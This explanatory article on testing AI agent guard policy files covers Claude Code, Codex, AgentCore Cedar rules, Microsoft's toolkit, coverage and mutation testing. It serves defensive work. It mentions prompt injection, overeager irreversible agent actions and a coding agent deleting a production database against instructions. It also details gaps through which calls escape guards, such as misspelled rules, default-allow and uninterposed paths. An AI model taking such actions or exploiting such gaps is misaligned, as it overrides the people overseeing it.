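# Testing Policy Files for AI Agent Guards Before Deployment

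## What is an agent guard, and what does its policy file contain?

An agent guard is software that decides whether an action proposed by an AI agent may run. The agent is a program built around a large language model, which reads a task, picks an action, reads the result and picks again until it finishes. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that send an email, edit a file, run a command or refund a customer. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The guard checks this call against the written rules in a policy file, then allows it, denies it or asks a person to decide.

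A policy file can cause two kinds of error. A false allow lets through a call that the intended policy forbids, and a false block stops a call that the intended policy permits. Either may go unnoticed until the agent is in use, and by then a false allow may have let it send an email or delete a file. Teams therefore test policy files before deployment, much as programmers test code. They write sample tool calls, label each with the decision it should receive, and run this collection, called the validation suite, against the policy.

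### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces output, so it cannot act on the world directly. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a surrounding program, the orchestrator, invokes tools based on that output. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and AgentCore is its service for building and running agents.) A guard sits between the output and the invocation. It intercepts calls and applies decisions at a place called the enforcement point.

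AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives a small example. The agent has a tool named `process_refund`, which takes an amount in dollars, and one rule permits refunds under $1,000. All calls pass through a gateway, which enforces the policy. Suppose the model proposes a $500 refund. The gateway holds the call and translates it into the policy language's terms. In the mapping that AWS documents, the tool becomes the "action", the caller becomes the "principal", and the arguments go into a record named `context.input`. The policy engine then checks the request against the rules. Since 500 is less than 1,000, the rule permits the call, the gateway forwards it, and the refund function runs. If the amount is $2,000, no rule permits the call, so the engine denies it and the refund function never receives it.

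Computer security has long used this arrangement. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the traditional design, in which an enforcement point intercepts the request, a decision point evaluates it, and a separate store holds the rules so that administrators can change them without changing the application.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses a guard's effect in one line of notation. At step *i*, an unguarded agent proposes a call *cᵢ*, the environment *E* executes it, and the agent receives the observation *oᵢ = E(cᵢ)*. With a policy *P*, the observation becomes *oᵢ = E(P(cᵢ))*, where *P(cᵢ)* is the call itself if the policy permits it and a fallback otherwise. As a fallback, the paper's research guard, also called Progent, can end the run, refer the matter to the user, or return an error message to the agent. By default it returns an error message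 that gives a reason for the refusal and invites the agent to try other tools or arguments, so the agent keeps working on the task after the call is blocked.

### Why the rules sit outside the model

Writing rules into the prompt is easier than using a guard, but the model processes those rules as more text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them. Baracaldo calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and traces a well-known accident to it, in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Models make unpredictable errors in ordinary use, and they are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page and the model takes it for an instruction. The model therefore cannot serve as the check on its own plans, and AWS concludes that designers should treat it as an untrusted actor.

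Developers can also code the checks into each tool. AWS acknowledges that such checks are more robust than prompts, but they spread security logic across many services, which makes it hard to audit. A policy file collects the rules in one place and makes them easier to test, since a tester can submit a made-up call without running a model.

Instructions to the model are still useful when an agent has a guard, because good instructions keep the agent from proposing calls that the guard would refuse. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can leave standing instructions in a file named `CLAUDE.md`. According to Anthropic, these influence what the model attempts but do not change what Claude Code allows.

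An outside guard can also use information that the model cannot alter. One of AWS's sample rules permits a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, so the model cannot change it, but the model writes the quantity in the tool call. The rule can limit the quantity to a range but cannot verify that the customer really ordered that many items.

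### The parts of a policy file

Products differ in syntax more than in substance. A short Claude Code file, adapted from the sample in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, looks like this:

```json
{ "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"] } }
```

The `Bash` tool runs shell commands. The text in brackets is a pattern for the command, where the asterisk matches any text. The deny rule blocks commands that begin with `git push`, which would send code to a shared repository. The allow rule lets the project's own scripts run without a prompt.

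Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox, an area in which the operating system limits the files and network connections they can reach. Its rules govern which commands may run outside. OpenAI's *Rules* gives this example, here without its optional fields:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

A Codex rule can require a person's approval for any command that begins with the words `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule's decision field sets this requirement. The field is optional, and a rule without it allows the command, so an author who forgets it grants permission by accident. A rule can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, which serve as a small test suite inside the policy file.

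AgentCore uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. With a short stand-in for the gateway's identifier, the refund rule reads:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

`permit` is the effect. `principal` alone places no limit on who makes the call. The next two lines name the tool and the gateway, and the `when` clause sets a condition on the arguments.

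| Part | Claude Code rule | Codex rule | Cedar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `Bash` | Shell commands that would run outside the sandbox | `process_refund` |
| Condition on arguments | Command begins with `git push` | First words are `gh pr view` | Amount below 1,000 |
| Caller | Not in the rule; the settings file that holds it fixes its scope | Not in the rule; the configuration layer fixes its scope | Anyone, though a rule can name users |
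| Effect | Deny | Ask a person | Allow |
| Precedence | Deny, then ask, then allow | Strictest decision wins | Forbid wins |
| When no rule matches | Depends on the mode | Sandbox and approval settings apply | Deny |

Conditions can also refer to context beyond the call. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* includes rules that depend on the time of day and, in Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every valid Cedar policy, on earlier events in the same session. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes, or keep a running total under a budget. To test such a rule, the tester must supply a history of events as well as a sample call. InfoQ (2026) points out that agents issue calls in parallel, so a rule that works for events in sequence can fail when they overlap. Cedar's tools for analysing all requests at once also cannot analyse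 policies with such conditions.

### Precedence and the default action

Two rules often match the same call. Under Cedar's "forbid wins" rule, a policy allows exactly the calls that match at least one `permit` and no `forbid`. Adding a `forbid` can only shrink that set, and adding a `permit` can only enlarge it. The order of the rules has no effect.

The drawback is that policy authors cannot make an exception to a prohibition by adding a permission. In Claude Code, a deny rule for every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if a narrower rule allows exactly that command. AWS gives a subtler example. One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the second cancels the first, so gold customers get no refunds.

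Under "first match by priority", the highest-ranking rule or layer that covers a call determines the decision. Shi and colleagues use forbid-wins within a single Progent policy, but they rank the policies of different parties and use a lower-ranking one only if none above it covers the call. Suppose an organisation's policy allows the agent to read everything in a shared folder, and a user's lower-ranking policy forbids reading the payroll file there. The agent may read the payroll file under first match by priority, but not under forbid-wins. Changing the ranking can change decisions even if every rule stays the same, so a test suite for such a policy needs calls for which the layers give different decisions.

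The default action applies to calls that no rule matches. Cedar and Progent deny them, and an AgentCore policy engine with no policies at all denies everything. In Claude Code, the default action depends on a mode that administrators or users set separately from the rules. Anthropic lists an ordinary mode that prompts for permission, a `dontAsk` mode that refuses anything not approved in advance, and a `bypassPermissions` mode that skips the prompts. The same rules can therefore give three different outcomes for an unlisted command, so a test result holds only for the mode used in the test. Codex passes commands that no rule matches to its sandbox and to an approval policy that, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, controls when the agent must stop and ask.

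The default determines what happens when a policy omits a tool by mistake. Under default-deny, the omission causes a false block, and the person whose work has stopped will probably complain. Under default-allow, it causes a false allow, which nobody reports because the work continues smoothly. OpenAI's own network policy for Codex falls between the two. It allows known destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so protection in unfamiliar cases depends on the person who answers the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those commands are likely harmless, but the figure suggests that an "ask" rule often has the same result as "allow", only more slowly.

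### Fixed rules and model judgement

Some guards hand the call to a second language model instead of applying fixed rules, largely because approval prompts are tiresome. Anthropic made such a mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar mode in Codex. When the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a separate reviewer agent receives the exact request and a condensed transcript of the session, without the first model's private reasoning. The reviewer applies a policy written in ordinary prose and returns a decision with a rationale.

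This arrangement can account for things that a pattern cannot, such as whether the user explicitly asked for a risky step, but it also makes mistakes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that the method "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". In their tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, theft of secrets or external uploads, and 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations or unintended data transfers.

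People can still write fixed rules carelessly, however. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. The engine applies such a rule consistently, but the rule lets almost any program run outside the sandbox.

Baracaldo recommends deterministic enforcement where people can state a rule exactly, and a model where the requirement is inherently vague. Many deployments mix the two. A Dogwood rule can compare a fixed threshold with a model's score for how much a text resembles an attack, and a Claude Code rule that requires a prompt still produces one in auto mode. One trial is enough to establish how a fixed rule decides a given call, as long as the file, engine and context stay the same. Testing a model's judgement takes many trials and produces a rate, which can change when the vendor replaces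 the model.

### Four places where a fault can lie

When a guard lets a harmful call through, the cause may be the intention, the written rule, the engine or the interception of calls.

The intention is what the people responsible want, and it can be flawed even when a rule expresses it exactly. For example, a shop might cap each refund at $1,000 without considering that one customer could receive twenty refunds.

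A policy rule can differ from what its author intended by a single character. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but gives a rule with the condition `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. Other mistakes are more dangerous because they allow actions the author meant to block. Claude Code accepts rules that name the `Write` tool and a path, but Anthropic warns that these rules never match, because the program checks file changes against `Edit` rules. A rule written this way to deny writes to a folder therefore doesn't protect it.

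The engine can misapply a correct rule, or change its behaviour between versions. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule that named a folder through a symbolic link, a kind of alias, did not cover the same folder under its real location. Later versions cover both on macOS and Linux, so an unchanged policy file now gives different decisions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) describes an unusually thorough defence against engine faults. AWS models the engine mathematically, proves properties of the model, and tests the working program against it. These checks cannot catch mistakes in the policy itself, such as typing `<` instead of `<=`.

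A guard cannot intercept an action that never reaches it. AgentCore's rules apply only to traffic that passes through its gateway, and Claude Code's file rules do not cover a script that opens files itself.

A test of the policy file compares the guard's decision on a sample call with an expected decision. It checks the written rule as interpreted by the version of the engine the tester runs. Only the expected decisions represent the author's intention, so an author who is wrong about what the policy should allow will write the same mistake into the rule and the test, and the test will pass. The test usually doesn't cover interception, because the tester hands the call straight to the engine. AWS's refund tutorial instead sends its $500 and $2,000 requests to the live gateway, which shows that the gateway applies the decisions it receives. It doesn't show whether the agent could reach the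 refund function without the gateway, which depends on the rest of the system.

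## How is a validation suite written and run?

To run a validation suite, a program called a test runner submits the sample calls to the policy engine and reports every decision that differs from the expected one. The worked example in Microsoft's *Policy Testing*, a chapter of the tutorial for the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, starts from a policy with five rules:

| Tool | Action | Priority | Reason |
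|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_database` | deny | 100 | Destructive |
| `transfer_funds` | deny | 90 | Sensitive; a person should decide |
| `send_email` | deny | 85 | Sensitive; a person should decide |
| `search_documents` | allow | 80 | Safe, read-only |
| `write_file` | deny | 70 | The agent does not need it |
| Any other tool | allow | (default) | |

Each rule checks only the tool's name. The engine tries the rules from the highest priority down and applies the first one that matches.

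The policy cannot require a person's approval, because the file format has no action for that. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, defines four actions: `allow`, `deny`, `block` (another name for `deny`) and `audit` (allow and log). The tutorial works around this by using the message attached to each rule. In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a few lines of Python search each denial's message for "requires human approval". If the phrase is there, the program sends the call to a reviewer instead of refusing it.

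### Checking the structure first

Before any test runs, the toolkit checks the policy file against a schema, a formal description of the fields and values the file may contain. The tutorial shows a rule that uses the operator `equals` where the schema requires `eq`. The loader rejects the file, gives the exact location of the error and lists the nine valid operators. The same check also runs from the command line and returns exit code 0 for a valid file, 1 for an invalid one and 2 for one it cannot find or parse. An automated build can read these codes and stop if the check fails.

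A structural check covers only the form of the file. If the author misspells the tool's name as `send_emial`, the file is still valid, but the rule never matches and the default allows the agent to send email. Some misspelled field names also pass the check. The specification requires engines to ignore unknown fields, so that older software can read newer files, and it makes "allow" the default for a file that sets none. If an author writes `default:` instead of `defaults:` above `action: deny`, the policy therefore allows every unlisted tool.

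A stricter check compares the rules with the descriptions of the agent's tools. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written policies into rules and then checked each rule this way. On two customer-service tasks, the checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. Some rules referred to arguments that the tool does not have. One blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login. A check of operators and field names would accept such rules. The same comparison works for rules that people write, though people may make these mistakes more or less often than the model did.

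### Eight scenarios and six inputs

The tutorial's tests, which it calls scenarios, sit in a separate file. Each one gives a context, which stands for the tool call, and an expected result:

```yaml
- name: transfer-funds-denied
  context: { tool_name: transfer_funds }
  expected_action: deny
```

The runner prints `8/8 scenarios passed`, but the eight scenarios contain only six distinct inputs. There is one for each of the five rules and one for `read_logs`, a tool that no rule names. The other two scenarios repeat `search_documents` and `delete_database`, with the expected result written as true or false instead of allow or deny. They show a second way to write a test but test nothing new about the policy.

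The expected decision for `read_logs` is "allow". The scenario confirms that the default works as configured, but it also records that default as correct. The same default will allow a tool developers add later, whatever that tool does.

The `search_documents` scenario would still pass if someone deleted the rule for that tool, because the default would allow the call anyway. Testers can find such gaps by breaking the policy on purpose and seeing which tests fail.

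The runner can have faults too. The short Python loop that Microsoft provides as an alternative to the command-line runner reads only the `expected_action` field and passes any scenario without it. The two true-or-false scenarios therefore always pass in that loop, as does any scenario whose author misspells `expected_action`. A tester can check for such faults by changing each kind of expected result to a wrong value once and confirming that the runner reports a failure.

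### Crossing roles, environments and tools

In production, several policy files often apply to the same call. The tutorial's next test combines files from two earlier chapters. Microsoft's *Capability Scoping* supplies one policy for the reader role and one for the admin role. The reader policy denies `delete_database`, `send_email` and `write_file`, while the admin policy denies only `delete_database`. Both allow everything else. Microsoft's *Conditional Policies* supplies an environment policy that denies every call in production at priority 100 and allows every call in development at priority 90.

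For each role, the engine merges the role's rules with the environment's rules and sorts them by priority. The test then tries every combination of 2 roles, 2 environments and 5 tools, which makes 20 cells:

| Tool | Reader, development | Reader, production | Admin, development | Admin, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_documents` | allow | deny | allow | deny |
| `write_file` | **allow** (expected: deny) | deny | allow | deny |
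| `send_email` | deny | deny | allow | deny |
| `delete_database` | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| `transfer_funds` | allow | deny | allow | deny |

Nineteen cells match the expected decisions. The one exception is a false allow that lets a reader write files in development. The rule that denies `write_file` to readers has priority 80, and the rule that allows everything in development has priority 90, so the engine applies the allow rule and never reaches the deny rule. Each file is correct by itself, and a test of either one alone would pass. Microsoft suggests raising the deny rule's priority to 95.

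Some of the 19 matching cells are worth rechecking. For example, the reader's rule against `send_email` has priority 90, the same as the rule that allows everything in development, and Microsoft warns that rule order decides such ties. The cell passes because the test loads the reader's policy before the environment policy. The opposite order would probably let readers send email.

The `transfer_funds` row has a different problem. Microsoft describes the reader as an agent that should only search and read, but the expected decision in the matrix allows a reader to transfer funds in development. No rule mentions the tool for readers, and whoever filled in the expected decisions accepted the result.

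The matrix also omits a third environment, staging, where teams try out software before release. Microsoft leaves it as an exercise for the student. Tested alone, the environment policy denies calls in staging because no rule matches and its default is "deny". In the combined set, under the specification, the default comes from the first file loaded, the role's policy, and is "allow". A reader or an admin in staging could therefore transfer funds, which a test of the environment policy alone would not reveal.

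### An edit that turns "ask" into "deny"

The tutorial's last example is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. Someone edits the message of the `transfer_funds` rule so that it ends in "is blocked" instead of "requires human approval". The program that handles approvals depends on the missing phrase, so the guard now refuses every transfer outright instead of letting a person approve it. A reviewer could easily take the edit for a change of wording, because the rule's condition, action and priority stay the same.

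The eight scenarios do not catch this false block. The expected action for `transfer_funds` is `deny`, and the engine returns `deny` both before and after the edit. Only the message differs, and the scenario does not check it, so the runner would print 8/8 both times.

To catch the change, a test must compare the guard's final action on the call with the expected one. Microsoft uses a small function that sorts results into three classes: "allow" if the engine allows the call, "escalate" if it denies the call with the approval phrase in the message, and "deny" otherwise. With "escalate" as the expected result, the test passes before the edit and fails after it.

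The opposite edit would be more dangerous. If someone added the phrase to the message for `delete_database`, a prohibition would become a request for approval, and a test for `deny` would still pass. Claude Code's users approve the great majority of permission prompts, so a reviewer might well let the deletion through.

In the tutorial's own files, the message for the rule that blocks production reads "all agent actions require approval". This is close to the phrase the function looks for but doesn't match it exactly, so the function classes these calls as flat denials, although anyone who reads the file would expect them to go to a reviewer.

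A format avoids the problem if "ask" is a separate decision. In an example from its documentation, Veto, another guard, returns `require_approval` for a transfer of 12,000, and a test can check for that value. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a preview of the toolkit's next policy layer, likewise has a separate `escalate` verdict.

### One rule or the whole rule set

In a Codex rule, example commands that the rule must cover go under `match`, and those that it must not cover go under `not_match`. OpenAI gives these examples, among others, for the rule that requires approval for `gh pr view`:

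```python
match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
```

Codex checks the examples when it loads the file, so the author learns of a mistake before the rule takes effect. The `not_match` example also documents a limit of the rule. Both commands display a proposed code change, but the second has an option between `pr` and `view`, so it does not begin with the words in the pattern.

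These examples test only whether one pattern matches, not the resulting decision. If the author forgets the `decision` field, the rule allows the command, and every example still passes because the pattern has not changed. Another rule may also apply to the same command. Suppose one rule allows all `git` commands and lists `git push` under `match`, while another forbids `git push`. The examples in both rules pass, but Codex refuses the command because it applies the strictest decision.

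To test the decision itself, the author can run `codex execpolicy check` with one or more rule files and a command. It prints all the matching rules and the strictest decision among them. For `git push`, it would list both rules and the decision `forbidden`. According to *codex-execpolicy*, the rule engine's documentation, a command that matches no rule produces an empty list and no decision. The sandbox and approval settings, which are not in the rule files, determine what happens to that command, so an empty list means neither "allow" nor "deny".

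Glean's *Test a policy* describes a panel where an author pastes the input and output of a real tool call to see whether a single rule matches. Rampart, a guard for coding agents, has an `explain` command that lists every matching policy and the final decision. Single-rule tests help an author get a pattern right, but the suite should record the decision of the whole set of policies, because that decision determines whether the call runs.

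### Choosing the cases

Testers can derive most of the cases from the policy file itself. The AWS refund policy, which permits refunds under $1,000 and denies everything else, needs at least these:

| Sample call | Expected decision | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $999 | Allow | The limit is too low |
| Refund of $1,000 | Deny | `<=` in place of `<` |
| Refund of $1,001 | Deny | A condition that excludes only $1,000 itself |
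| Refund of −$50 | Deny | No lower limit |
| Refund with no amount | Deny | The engine treats a missing amount as zero |
| Refund with text as the amount | Deny | The engine accepts text as a number |
| `close_account`, which no rule names | Deny | The default is "allow" |

The AWS rule would fail one of these tests. Minus 50 is less than 1,000, so the rule permits a negative refund unless the gateway or the refund function rejects it.

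Each rule needs a test call that it should affect and a similar call that it should leave alone. A policy that denies everything would pass a suite made up only of forbidden calls. Rampart's benchmark has this weakness because it tests a policy only against known attack commands. In the sample output, the policy blocks 231 of 247, or 93.5%. This figure doesn't measure false blocks, so testers should also test the policy on ordinary commands that the agent needs.

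Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* shows why a validation suite should test permitted behaviour as well as forbidden behaviour. The company tried to stop a demonstration banking agent from giving in to people who falsely claimed authority. On 120 test cases, a stricter prompt eliminated the forbidden behaviour but raised the error rate on permitted behaviour from 27% to 47%. Testing only forbidden requests would have missed that increase.

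A suite should test values at and beside each limit, because faults in a numeric condition often affect only a narrow range of values. AWS's faulty rule for refunds of "$500 or less" goes wrong at only one whole-dollar amount, $500, so tests at $100 and $900 would both pass. AWS's own test calls, for $500 and $2,000, would give the expected results with any limit above $500 and up to $2,000. Counts need the same tests. A sample rule from Microsoft applies when the number of tool calls "exceeds dev limit of 50", so a count of 50 should pass and a count of 51 should not.

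**Missing fields.** In Microsoft's engine, a condition on a missing field is false and raises no error. This is harmless for a permission under default-deny, because the engine refuses the call. For a prohibition under default-allow, the engine can allow a call it should block. For example, if a production call arrives without its `environment` field, the rule that blocks production does not match, and the tutorial's combined policies allow a reader to transfer funds in production. The specification requires the engine to deny a call when evaluation fails with an unexpected error, but a missing field does not count as one.

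The effect of a wrong type is harder to predict. The specification lets each implementation decide what happens when a rule compares text with a number, and the toolkit has implementations in five programming languages. Testers should therefore run these cases on the implementation they will deploy.

**Unlisted tools.** An invented tool name is enough to test the default. Testers should also go through the agent's real list of tools, so that somebody decides whether the default is acceptable for each one.

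If two rules can match the same call but give different decisions, the suite needs to include a call that matches both. The tutorial's five-rule policy has no overlaps because each rule names a different tool. Overlaps appear when the engine merges the role policies with the environment policy, whose rules apply to every tool. Microsoft could test all 20 combinations. Adding a staging environment would raise the number to 30, and each further field would multiply it again. In larger policies, testers have to pick the combinations in which rules disagree or have equal priority.

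It helps if someone other than the rule's author writes some of the cases, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends, because an author can easily repeat a wrong assumption in the test.

### Running the suite on every change

A decision can change when someone edits the policy, alters a tool or upgrades the engine, so the suite should run after each of these. HashiCorp's *Write and run policy tests*, which concerns rules for cloud infrastructure, recommends that teams run the tests before a new policy takes effect and after every update, and that they keep the tests in the same repository as the policies. For the Microsoft toolkit, two commands cover the basic checks:

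```
python -m agent_os.policies.cli validate policy.yaml
python -m agent_os.policies.cli test policy.yaml scenarios.yaml
```

Both commands return a nonzero exit code on failure. Teams usually have a server that builds and tests each proposed change, and they can set it to reject the change when either fails.

An edit to a policy often changes some decisions on purpose, so the tester has to separate intended changes from accidental ones. Microsoft's *Policy Versioning* does this by running the same calls through the old and new versions. In its example, the legal department wants a flat ban on `send_email`, but the person making the edit also removes the approval phrase from `transfer_funds`. The comparison shows that both tools changed from "escalate" to "deny". Only `send_email` is on the list of expected changes, so the check reports `transfer_funds` as a regression.

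The new version also raises the priority of the `write_file` rule from 70 to 95. The comparison shows no effect because the test loads only one file, and the priority matters only when the engine also loads the environment policy. A comparison should therefore load the same files, in the same order, as the deployed guard.

mosiddi (2026), in *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, a post on a Microsoft blog, describes how the toolkit's developers automate their checks. One set runs on the developer's machine before each commit, and others run on the server, because developers can skip the local checks. A policy workflow starts whenever a YAML file or the engine's source code changes. It validates the policy files and then runs the unit tests of the policy command-line tool. Those tests concern the toolkit's own software, so a team that copies the workflow must add its own scenarios.

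The local check selects files whose names contain "polic", but according to its specification, the engine also loads files named `governance.yaml` from each folder. A team that uses such files should make sure the check includes them.

**Changes to the tools.** A workflow that starts only when YAML files or engine code change will not run when a developer adds a tool in Python. Under default-allow, the agent can use the new tool even though nobody has tested a call to it. Renaming a tool can be worse, because the old rule stops matching. If `send_email` becomes `send_message`, the default allows the call, and the suite still passes because its scenarios use the old name. To prevent both problems, the build can take the current list of tools from the agent's code and fail if a rule or scenario refers to a tool that no longer exists, or if a tool has no scenario.

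Microsoft's banking agent had a fault of this sort. Developers had written and tested an authorisation check for deposit accounts. Services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never called it. Tests of the check could not reveal the gap, because the check returned the correct result whenever a service called it.

An engine change alters only the software that interprets the policy, while the policy and the suite stay the same. Kyverno's *Testing Policies*, written for an engine that applies rules to Kubernetes clusters, suggests simulating an upgrade by changing the engine's version number in the test workflow. The same method would have suited the change in how Claude Code treats symbolic links.

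Users of the Agent Governance Toolkit face a larger change, because Microsoft plans to make the Agent Control Specification the policy language of the next version. Microsoft has shared test cases that check whether the .NET and Rust versions return the same verdicts for the same inputs. These cases don't test whether a team has translated its own policy correctly, so the team has to run its existing suite against the new version, with `escalate` as the expected decision wherever the old policy relied on a phrase in a message.

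## How much of a policy does a suite exercise, and does that find faults?

A policy can pass every test in a suite even if the tests leave much of it untried. Coverage measures the share of the policy's rules or conditions that the tests exercise. Researchers check whether high coverage helps find faults by planting faults in a policy and counting how many the suite detects.

Most of these experiments use XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, a standard for writing access rules in XML. An XACML policy has a target, which defines the requests the policy applies to, and a list of rules. Each rule has an effect (permit or deny), usually its own target, and sometimes a condition. A combining algorithm determines the result when rules conflict, as precedence does in an agent guard.

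### Coverage criteria on a small example

Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, made an early attempt to define coverage for such policies. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018), in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, later defined a stricter family of criteria and explained them with a sample policy from a demonstration application called Kmarket. The policy applies to customers with the role "blue". Any denial overrides a permission, and there are three rules:

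1. Deny purchases of liquor or medicine.
2. Deny purchases of more than 10 drinks.
3. Permit any purchase.

Rule coverage, the simplest criterion, requires each rule to take effect in at least one test. Three test purchases are enough here: liquor, 11 drinks and a loaf of bread.

Decision coverage requires every target and condition to evaluate to true in one test, false in another, and an error in a third, for example because the request lacks a value that the rule needs.

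Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each part of a multi-part target or condition can change the outcome while the other parts stay the same. The criterion comes from aviation, where the DO-178B standard requires it for level-A software, the most critical class. If all *n* parts are joined by "and", or all by "or", *n* + 1 tests are enough, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. Kmarket's first rule has two parts, so it needs three tests: liquor, medicine, and a product that is neither.

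The table lists one set of tests for the three rules. Each criterion also needs the tests of the weaker criteria above it.

| Request | Correct result | Weakest criterion that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue customer, liquor | Deny | Rule coverage |
| Blue customer, 11 drinks | Deny | Rule coverage |
| Blue customer, bread | Permit | Rule coverage |
| Blue customer, 10 drinks | Permit | Decision coverage |
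| Gold customer, bread | Policy does not apply | Decision coverage |
| No role given | Error | Decision coverage |
| Blue customer, no product given | Error | Decision coverage |
| Blue customer, drinks, no amount given | Error | Decision coverage |
| Blue customer, medicine | Deny | MC/DC |

Suppose the author leaves out the amount in the second rule, so that it denies all drinks. The three rule-coverage tests still pass, but the test with 10 drinks fails. If the author forgets medicine in the first rule, only the last test in the table fails.

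Rule-pair coverage requires a test for every two rules that can apply to the same request. It leaves out rules that apply to every request, such as Kmarket's third, because they also apply in any test of another rule. Kmarket's other two rules cover different products, so rule-pair coverage requires no tests for Kmarket.

Rule-pair coverage is more useful for the combined role and environment policies in Microsoft's tutorial. The one false allow there, which lets the reader role write a file in development, occurs where two rules overlap, so a tester aiming for rule-pair coverage would have had to include that case.

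### Breaking the policy on purpose

Coverage records which parts of the policy the tests reached, but a test can reach a faulty part and still pass. Mutation testing directly checks whether the suite detects faults. A program makes many copies of the policy, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite has detected, or "killed," a mutant if at least one test produces a different decision on the mutant than on the original.

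Some mutants give the same decision as the original on every possible call. No test can detect these equivalent mutants, so the score leaves them out:

mutation score = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The method assumes that policy authors mostly make small mistakes, and that tests that catch small mistakes also tend to catch larger ones. In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon mention some evidence for the second assumption but regard both as open to question.

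Microsoft's five-rule tutorial policy, with its default of "allow", is small enough to mutate by hand. The six distinct calls in its suite, one for each named tool and one for the unlisted `read_logs`, give these results for 16 mutants:

| Change to the policy | Mutants | Detected | Survive | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one rule match every tool | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete one rule | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
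| Loosen `eq` to `contains` in one rule | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Change the default from "allow" to "deny" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The suite has full rule coverage, but its mutation score is 10 out of 14, or 71%.

`read_logs` is the only scenario that detects the changed default or the change that makes the `write_file` rule deny every tool that no higher rule covers. Without it, the suite would still cover all five rules, but its mutation score would fall to 8 out of 14, or 57%.

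Both equivalent mutants involve the rule that allows `search_documents`, which is redundant because the default is "allow". Deleting or loosening the rule is harmless only while that default stays in place. If the rule is missing when the team switches to default-deny, the guard will falsely block `search_documents`.

The four surviving mutants come from the rules that deny a tool. With `contains`, the rule against `delete_database` also blocks a tool named `delete_database_table`, which the original policy allows by default. No scenario uses such a name, so every test passes. If the agent will only ever have the six tools in the suite, these four mutants are also equivalent to the original, because no call would get a different decision.

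To detect the survivors, the tester has to add calls with similar names and decide what the guard should do with them. Most people would probably want to block `delete_database_table`. In that case the new test fails on the original policy and passes on the mutant, so the supposed fault is closer to what the policy's author intended. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020) similarly note in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies* that if the original policy fails a test derived from a mutant, the altered part of the mutant may be correct.

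Reordering the rules in this file has no effect, because no two rules match the same tool. Order does matter in the combined policy, as the false allow for `write_file` showed, so testers should mutate all the files the guard loads together.

A mutation score also depends on each test's expected decision. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues ran each test on the original policy and recorded the response as the expected decision. This is reasonable for comparing testing methods on policies that researchers assume are correct. A team that does the same with its own untested policy learns only whether the suite would detect a change to that policy, and the suite can get a perfect score even if the policy was wrong from the start.

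### Full rule coverage, half the faults

Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, compared coverage with mutation scores on 11 XACML policies. They tried three ways of choosing requests:

| Requests | Average number | Average rule coverage | Average share of mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Subset of the random requests with the same coverage | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
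| Requests that a tool called Cirg generated | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

Cirg makes an altered version of the policy and looks for a request that the two versions decide differently. Its requests exercised nearly every rule but missed about four in ten mutants. In the first two rows, the smaller set reached the same rules as the 50 random requests, but its mutant detection rate was nine percentage points lower, so tests can be useful even when they add no coverage.

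Low coverage, however, was a reliable sign of poor fault detection, because a fault in a rule cannot change any test result if no test reaches that rule. On one policy for a conference system, the random requests triggered none of the 15 rules and detected none of the 82 mutants.

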